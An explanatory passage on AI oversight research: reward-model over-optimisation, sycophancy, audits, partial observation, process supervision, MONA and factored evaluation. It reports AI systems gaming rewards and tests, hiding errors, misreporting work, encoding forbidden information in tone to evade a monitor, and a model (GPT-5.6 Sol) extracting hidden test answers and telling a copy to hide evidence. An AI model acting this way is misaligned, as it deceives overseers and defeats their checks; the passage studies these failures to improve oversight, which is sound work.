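Newer experiments suggest that quality may level off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what share of the gain in a reward model's score had no matching gain in true score:

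$$\text{unbacked share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in true score}}{\text{gain in reward model's score}}$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run, it grew from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600, while the true score levelled off. A developer who planned to stop training when quality fell would have had no warning.

Models learned different behaviours from different reward models. Wang and colleagues built reward models from two different language models, Qwen and Llama, and trained them on the same preferences. Neither kind could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details. When the researchers asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, models trained with it invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such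 as explaining how to look something up. One model trained with it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10%, and another left 98% unanswered, up from 21%.

These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and other AI models supplied both the preferences and the measure of true quality. The exact percentages may not hold for large models or human ratings.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. It is the form of this problem people are most likely to meet in everyday use, because the person who asks the question may also rate the answer. Someone who has decided to have laser eye surgery may prefer an answer that praises the decision to one that warns about dry eyes.

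*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' study of preference data from Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering. In tests that year, some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented.

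But training with a reward model doesn't always make sycophancy worse. Wang and colleagues asked their models 300 factual questions, with and without a suggestion that a wrong answer was right. Before reinforcement learning, the suggestion raised the share of answers that repeated the error by 57 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. Afterwards, the suggestion raised it by between 49 and 67 points, so sycophancy was about as severe as before.

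The reward models gave similar scores to answers that followed the wrong suggestion and answers that didn't, so training neither rewarded nor penalised sycophancy. If evaluators' choices had led the reward models to favour agreement, sycophancy would probably have grown. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also links changes in a model's behaviour to the preference data and proposes ways to examine that data.

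### More time and better information

A typical reader needs about 15 minutes for a 5,000-token passage, so the evaluators in the reading task had time to read only about a fifth of it. Longer time limits would probably have helped, since the readers who set the correct answers had no limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits or more capable evaluators. AI critics that point out errors might save evaluators time.

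There is better evidence for giving the evaluator more information. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. Programming evaluators also became better at judging how confident to be. The critics' rerun also supports giving more information, because accuracy improved greatly only when the model and the reward model had the whole passage.

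More ratings can also make a reward model harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues used reward models to select the best of 64 answers. With reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the gain in reward score was not matched by a gain in true quality, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000. The comparisons came from the same models used to define true quality. If human raters share a misconception, collecting more of their ratings would not correct it.

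### Penalties for drifting from the original model

The drift penalty that RLHF usually includes grows as training makes an answer more likely than it was originally. If r is the reward model's score for answer y, then the model receives

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π₀ and π are the answer's probabilities before training and now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.46 points.

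In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve true quality at a given distance from that point. Wang and colleagues found that the true score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a weak penalty, and by at most 0.007 with stronger ones. The penalty can limit the decline, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and it can hold back real improvements.

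### Fresh ratings

A reward model becomes less reliable as the model in training produces answers less like those that people rated. One remedy is to collect ratings of the new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this, in which a reward model again supplied the ratings in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds up to that point.

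Keeping old ratings matters because a model that improves stops making some kinds of mistake. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can mislead developers about an automated checker. The researchers trained a model on school maths problems where a successful solution needed both the right answer and the right format. The share of solutions in the right format rose from 42% to 98%. The chance that the format checker scored a random successful solution above a random failed one fell from 92% to 51%, about as good as guessing.

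The checker could still recognise a badly formatted solution, but there were hardly any left. Almost all the remaining failures had the right format and the wrong answer, which a format checker can't detect. Retraining a checker only on the improved model's output can weaken it. In tests on heart recordings, a checker retrained this way got worse at catching the kind of mistake that had become rare. Including enough examples of that mistake in the training data prevented this.

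### Random audits

Developers can also check a random sample of answers more carefully during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the true score for audited answers, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated them by too much. They compared frequent audits with small penalties to rare audits with large ones, keeping the product of audit rate and penalty constant. They had AI judges compare the trained models' answers with the original model's.

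| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Audits of 2% of answers, fines ten times as large | 67.2% |
| Audits of 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower score from two different reward models | 61.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with very large fines, probably in part because a few heavily fined answers can dominate a training step. The common remedies in the last two rows did worse than no audits.

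The audits were feasible because AI models carried them out. This training run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% of them meant about 61,000 audits. People would need about 1,000 hours to do them at one minute each, or more than 110,000 hours at the 109 minutes GDPval's experts took to assess a piece of work.

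## Should people judge an agent's actions or their results?

An auditor who checks an agent's work has to choose among several kinds of evidence, and bad work can look good in any of them. The agent usually writes a report of what it did. The auditor can also inspect the final result, such as an edited website. If the agent's software keeps a record of its actions, the auditor can check every command it ran and every page it changed.

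### Reports, final states and records

Suppose a firm tells an agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent moves the complaint form from the home page to a page three menus deep. Suppose also that 1,000 customers a month have a problem with the firm's products, both before and after the move. If the share of them who complain drops from 10% to 6%, complaints fall from 100 a month to 60.

The agent might report that it simplified the site's menus and that complaints fell by 40%. Both statements would be true. An agent can also mislead people with false statements, but here it only has to leave out where the form went.

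The final state includes the number of complaints, which the firm can count without trusting the agent. But the firm would also receive 60 complaints if the agent had left the form alone and fixed 40% of the problems. A manager looking through the website could find the form, but would notice something wrong only if they remembered where it used to be. The final state also leaves out anything the agent did and then undid.

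The record of actions includes the edit that moved the form, but someone still has to find it, perhaps among thousands of others, and realise why it matters when the agent has labelled it "tidy up menu". If the agent used a tool that the software doesn't log, the record will be incomplete. Even a complete record doesn't show how customers reacted. The firm could find that out by asking a random sample of customers whether they had a problem. Their answers would show that problems are as common as before, and the record would then help explain why fewer people complain.

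### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

People who rate an agent during training often see only part of what it did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents by having non-experts compare pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their surroundings. This was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define. Teaching it took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time.

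The method failed on a grasping task where the clips didn't show depth clearly. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. They could do so because they had noticed the problem and knew what information the evaluators lacked.

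### What partial observation does to training

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of an agent's behaviour. Their main result assumes that:

- the agent sees everything relevant, but the evaluator sees only certain observations, such as a log file;
- the same events always produce the same observations;
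- the evaluator has a fixed belief, which may be wrong, about what probably happened behind each set of observations;
- the evaluator compares observations by their expected value under this belief, and is more likely to choose the better one, following the same formula as a reward model;
- the training system has enough comparisons to learn these probabilities exactly.

Real evaluators are less consistent than this, so Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

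In one small example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can install CUDA normally, install it with error messages turned off, or stop. The agent gets 1 point for installing the driver and another 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure.

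Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Suppose also that if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values a log with no CUDA message at −2, the average of −5 and 1. Hiding the failure therefore looks two points better to the evaluator than showing it, although it is actually one point worse. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

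| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide errors unless the evaluator were more suspicious. With these values, training favours logs that show errors once the evaluator believes a silent log has more than a 5 in 6 chance of hiding a failure.

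But an evaluator's suspicion can also make training favour the worse action. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4. Training would then favour trying to install CUDA with full logging, which has a true value of −2.5, because the evaluator can see from the log that the agent hid nothing.

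Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation* and the wasteful attempt to look honest *overjustification*. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look equally good, then training will produce at least one of these problems. The proof starts from the fact that, on average,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

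When an agent switches from the best behaviour to the one that looks best to the evaluator, its apparent value rises and its true value falls, so apparent value minus true value increases. This difference can increase only if the evaluator overestimates the agent more or underestimates it less.

A training system with an exact model of what the evaluator sees and believes could correct some of these errors, but not all. A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, valuing both at 11 leads to the same choices as valuing a normal success at 1 and a success with error messages off at 21. The system couldn't distinguish these cases however much feedback it received, and if it learned the values 1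 and 21, it would turn error messages off.

To state this generally, let G be a list of the true values of everything the agent might do, and let B be a table of the evaluator's beliefs. The evaluator's choices reveal only the product BG, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose there is another list of values, G′, that the training system could also represent and for which

$$BG' = 0$$

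Then G + G′ explains the feedback exactly as well as G does, so the feedback identifies the true values only if G′ must be a list of zeros.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator, in four cases where ordinary RLHF had led to the wrong behaviour. The correction led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, nobody can write down everything that a person reading a log believes might have happened. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what they can't see, or combining many partial views that are easy to obtain with a few full ones that take more effort.

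### Marking the working or the answer

If evaluators can see an agent's steps, they can judge those as well as the result. Researchers first compared the two approaches on mathematics. *Outcome supervision* means marking only the final answer, while *process supervision* means marking each step of the working. Faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Marking the steps can catch this and show the learner where it went wrong, but doing so takes a skilled person much longer than using an answer key.

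*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback could produce correct final answers with fewer labels than process feedback. To get correct reasoning as well, researchers needed process feedback or an approximation of it. The paper recommends outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback in most other cases.

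*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, with up to 200 per problem, and varied only the labels. To get enough labels, it used a large reward model instead of human markers. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than checking answers against a key, probably because the large model could reject some solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. *TextualVerifier* (2025) puts the accuracy of process supervision at 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

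Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Step labels from people are reliable but expensive, so process supervision usually depends on a model trained to judge steps. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a system trained directly on such a model's scores can learn to exploit the model's errors. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that these judging models also typically failed on mathematics harder than two standard sets of problems. A program that compares an answer with a key is much harder to exploit, although it still accepts answers that are right by luck.

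Rewarding correct final verdicts can improve a model's judgement of individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to predict whether solutions were correct, rewarding only the final prediction. The model also got better at judging individual steps in its written reasoning, without any step labels. This makes sense in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so looking for wrong steps helps the model predict whether a solution is correct.

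An agent can take a bad step that improves the measured result. Moving the complaint form reduced complaints, so a model trained to predict the number of complaints would not learn to rate the move as a mistake. People also often can't tell whether a single action was right until its effects appear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that step-level judges for agents therefore rely on estimates from eventual outcomes. Such an estimate would give the agent a high score for moving the form, because complaints later fell.

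### Rewarding an action before its effects are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that keeps later results out of the score for each action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \text{expected later rewards}$$

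where r is the immediate reward. With MONA, it learns to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval, based on a forecast of how much the action will help later. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer examines the action and forecasts how useful it will be, without seeing what happens next.
3. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely, using only the immediate reward and this forecast.
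4. The agent takes its next action, which gets its own score and doesn't change the score of any earlier action.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent that moves the complaint form gets its reward when complaints fall. With MONA, the agent gets a reward only if the overseer looks at the edit and expects it to help. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because an edit with no apparent benefit gets no reward.

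If later rewards still count towards earlier actions, an agent scored on each step can learn steps that look acceptable but together produce an undeserved final reward. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents using exactly the same rewards and varied only whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, and then a trivial program that always returned that answer. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

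Another experiment shows how much can stay hidden in a complete record. The model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any reference to nationality.

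With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

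The penalty did not cause the model to use this code. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded references to nationality, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They think this is because the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents that counted rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score with both, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to count rewards over more steps to do the task well. Even with large errors, some number of steps allowed it to perform well without blocking the camera.

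MONA's protection can disappear if the overseer bases approval on an action's actual results instead of its expected ones. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the score that a fixed copy of the model achieved using the summary. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again.

### What MONA gives up

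MONA can limit an agent to ideas that its overseer understands. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players thought was a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Learning from results was safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. But when a strange edit to a website reduces complaints, the agent may have found a brilliant improvement or hidden the complaint form, and we can't tell which from the number of complaints.

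An agent trained with MONA can still outperform people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecasts correctly give the value of letting an expert continue from each point, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert. An overseer may also recognise a good action they would not have thought of. A more cautious overseer could approve only actions that fit their own plan for finishing the task, but this would restrict the agent further.

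MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. For example, a model can write a program that recognises its own test inputs and returns the expected answers, or the agent in the complaints example could describe its edit so persuasively that the overseer approves it. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, which gets harder as agents can do more in a single action. MONA can't rule out longer tricks either, because an agent may stumble on the first part of one.

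The experiments made cheating easy, and the language-model tasks had only two steps, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary work. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for future systems whose reward hacking people may not notice. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can usually detect and fix reward hacking in those.

### How a ruling on cheating changed a score

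When evaluators find a trick in the record, someone still has to decide how to count it. METR had to do this when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

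METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Cheating like this can produce a final state that passes the test, so an evaluator has to look at how the model got there. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

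| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the lowest figure with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

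A model's score depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the four tasks on which it cheated. Excluding them may bias the score, because those tasks may differ from the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding cheating left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

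The right rule depends on what someone wants to know. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job within the rules, but it may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing result by any means. This is useful to someone worried about what the model might break into, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can write the software. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI.

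The fairness of a ruling also depends on the instructions the agent was given. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If nobody told the complaints agent to leave the form where it was, the firm can still call the move a failure, but only after the fact. An instruction to "reduce the problems that lead customers to complain, and keep the form easy to find" would rule out this trick, though not others the firm hasn't imagined.

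METR also saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, and credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Training a model to remove suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, much as the loan model hid nationality from its monitor. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release can't settle this, because that would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

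## Can a hard judgement be split into ones people can make?

An overseer can usually judge one small action more reliably than a long plan. *Factored evaluation* likewise splits the evaluator's own task into smaller parts. An evaluator who can't tell which of two answers is better asks easier questions that bear on the choice. If the answers to those are also too hard to judge, the evaluator asks still easier questions, until some of the answers can be checked directly.

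### Project Habakkuk

Stuhlmüller demonstrates this with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Two experts read the Wikipedia article about the project, and a judge who hasn't read it must decide whether the project could have worked. One expert says the approach had fundamental problems. The other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. One of the two is told to be accurate and honest, while the other tries to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer.

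Both answers sound plausible, so the judge works down through sub-questions:

1. What is the best argument that the project could have worked? The television programme *MythBusters* showed that people can build a boat out of pykrete.
2. How strong is that argument? One expert calls it strong, but the other replies that the *MythBusters* team didn't think pykrete would work at scale.
3. If that reply is true, does it refute the argument? Yes, because a small boat shows little about an aircraft carrier.
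4. Is the reply true? Each expert offers a quotation from the article. One describes pykrete as bulletproof. In the other, the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier.

The judge needs no other knowledge to see that the quotation about the aircraft carrier clearly answers the last question. Each answer then helps the judge answer the question above it. The reply is true, so it refutes the argument, which gives the judge less reason to believe that the project could have worked. In Ought's version, a new judge handles each sub-question and sees only that question and the experts' answers to it.

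Returning to the original question is the weakest step, because defeating one argument for an answer doesn't prove the opposite answer. Asking for the *best* argument helps, since an expert with a better one should have used it, but this assumes the expert could find the best argument.

### Two training procedures

Working through a tree of questions by hand takes a lot of effort for one verdict. Two proposals from 2018 would have AI do most of the work.

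In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a model learns to copy the answers that a person gives with the model's own help:

1. A person splits a question into sub-questions, the current model answers them, and the person combines the results into an answer.
2. Another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.
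3. This imitator takes the person's place and, with the main model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly, without splitting anything.

These steps run at the same time and repeat. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If every question splits into three, five levels of splitting involve 364 questions (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243), but the person never handles more than one split at a time.

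Christiano and colleagues describe a choice between two designs for a public transport system, whose results would take ten years to appear. Instead of waiting, a person could ask about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Someone still has to decide how much a better service for some passengers is worth. The model is supposed to learn such values from how the person combines the answers.

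*Recursive reward modelling* trains on ratings instead. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe it as follows:

1. People rate an assistant's work on simple tasks, and developers use a reward model built from those ratings to train the assistant.
2. The assistant helps people rate solutions to a harder task.
3. A new reward model learns from the assisted ratings, and developers use it to train a more capable system.
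4. That system becomes the assistant for a task that is harder still.

When a system is learning to write fantasy novels, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the evaluator wouldn't have to read every draft. But the assistants have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks the dialogue, training may make the dialogue worse without lowering the rating. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division leaves out. They leave open whether each assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next system.

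### How errors accumulate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verdict depends on 20 judgements, all of them necessary, and that an evaluator gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose that three people make each judgement independently and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

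$$0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 = 0.99275$$

The chance that all 20 majorities are right is 0.99275^20, or about 86%. This gain disappears if the three evaluators share every misunderstanding, because they then always vote the same way. The table also includes a case where they share only some misunderstandings. In every row, each evaluator is right 95% of the time.

| Who makes each judgement | Chance that all 20 are right |
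|---|---|
| One evaluator | 36% |
| Three evaluators with independent errors | 86% |
| Three evaluators who share a mistake on 2% of judgements and otherwise err independently | 63% |
| Three evaluators who share every mistake | 36% |

In the 63% case, more evaluators would help very little. Even an unlimited number would reach only 67%, because the shared mistakes would remain.

Combining different kinds of evaluator can reduce shared mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, on questions related to overseeing AI. The two models' errors correlated at 0.60, while errors by people and a model correlated at 0.41. Adding a person to a panel of models may therefore help more than adding another model, provided the person is about as accurate.

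The final verdict can be correct even when some of the 20 judgements are wrong, so the 36% figure doesn't mean that the verdict is wrong the other 64% of the time. Suppose each judgement is about one step of an argument, and the argument passes only if evaluators approve every step. A sound argument then passes 36% of the time. An argument with one faulty step passes only about 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.95^19), because the evaluators would have to miss the fault and raise no false alarm elsewhere. Under this rule, accumulated errors mostly cause evaluators to reject good work.

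That may be acceptable when bad work is dangerous. But a dishonest expert would put the fault where evaluators are least likely to notice it. If they caught it only 40% of the time, the faulty argument would pass 23% of the time, not far below the rate for sound ones.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes tests in which people judged answers about album reviews they hadn't read. A judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts could mislead the judge but couldn't invent quotations. Many of the trees of sub-questions became too large to finish. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked on 42 sub-questions for over two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then let the experts agree to explore only one branch, much as in a debate. It also concluded that several people should vote on each sub-question, because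 even skilled participants made mistakes. At that stage, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

For its next experiment, Ought (2020) used prepared arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. An argument passed only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid. Ought analysed arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones.

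| What judges saw | Share of true claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that were true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, in separate steps | 42% | 91% | 69% |

When the judgement was split into separate steps, judges accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. This is expected, because a claim is accepted only if it passes every step.

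The 69% is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the result depended on how Ought combined them, and Ought chose the best settings for each row after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy with separate steps fell to 59% or 55%. The 69% also comes from only 49 claims, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points, and that margin doesn't account for the choice of settings.

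The comparison between 65% and 69% tests splitting, but Ought couldn't tell whether that difference was real. The larger rise from 55% to 69% doesn't measure the benefit of splitting, because the judges in the top row had no evidence at all and any relevant quotation should have helped them. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent from Ought.

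### Puzzles, books and maths problems

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy was slightly lower on questions that needed more levels of splitting, because each answer relied on several correct answers from the level below. Christiano and colleagues point out that the tests don't show whether people can split interesting real questions.

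The first large test on ordinary text was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The system cut a book into short passages, summarised each one, then summarised groups of summaries until it had one for the whole book. People compared summaries at each level by reading only the text that went into them. Without this division, they would have had to read the entire book, and each comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much.

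The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. They usually included important events but often missed important details or the broader context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* jumps from the brutality of politics to a woman called Laura with breast cancer, then to Middle East policy. Wu and colleagues had tried to prevent such gaps by showing the model its summaries of earlier passages. The tree of summaries did make it easier for readers to trace an apparent error back to the passage it came from.

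Current models can read a whole novel at once and often don't need a task split for them. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a model that reasoned through each school maths problem in one go got 93.2% right, while a method that divided problems into sub-tasks got 92.3% right and used about six times as many tokens. These results are for solving problems, so they provide little evidence on whether splitting helps a person check a solution.

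### What can go missing between the parts

A judge can evaluate a quotation sensibly and still be wrong. One of Ought's false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was spread through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression.

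Missing evidence was even harder to expose. In another argument, the sub-claims established that a film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a ban in China. Together they seemed to support the claim that the reviewer was glad the film's *political message* had spread, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which can't directly show that something is missing from a text. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted and found that overlooked gaps of this kind had contributed to eight. It proposed letting experts explain their objections in their own words.

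Some questions may be impossible to split without changing their meaning. Two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together, so an evaluator who checked each separately would approve both. The evaluator could add a question about the combination, but 20 medicines make 190 pairs, and some harms may occur only when three are taken together. A review can also convey that a film is good through the combined effect of several paragraphs, without any single sentence that could be quoted to show it.

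Bowkis and colleagues argue that sub-questions can remain fuzzy even when someone has divided the task well. Their example is an assessment of whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. One sub-question might be how relevant an experiment on a different, specially built model is to the new system. Experts can disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each sub-question clearly and correctly.

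Combining the answers can be just as hard. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be one in ten. So even if reviewers judge each paper correctly, someone who combines their judgements could still be far too confident that the system is safe.

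Sometimes a question needs more expertise than any one person has, but specialists can still rule answers out. For example, a heart specialist may know that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate how accurate an AI system is. In a simple case, each question has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the system's answer is the one ruled out in a share c of cases, then

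$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (K-1)c$$

With five options and a share of 10%, the system's accuracy is 60%. This is an average over many questions, so a particular patient can't tell from it whether to trust the diagnosis.

### Are the parts easy enough?

In reply to their own objection, Bowkis and colleagues say that dividing a judgement is still useful if people can judge each sub-question more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this holds for AI safety research. Christiano and colleagues require even less. They think a person working with several copies of a model only has to do slightly better than one copy alone, because the model can learn from the improvement and the process can repeat.

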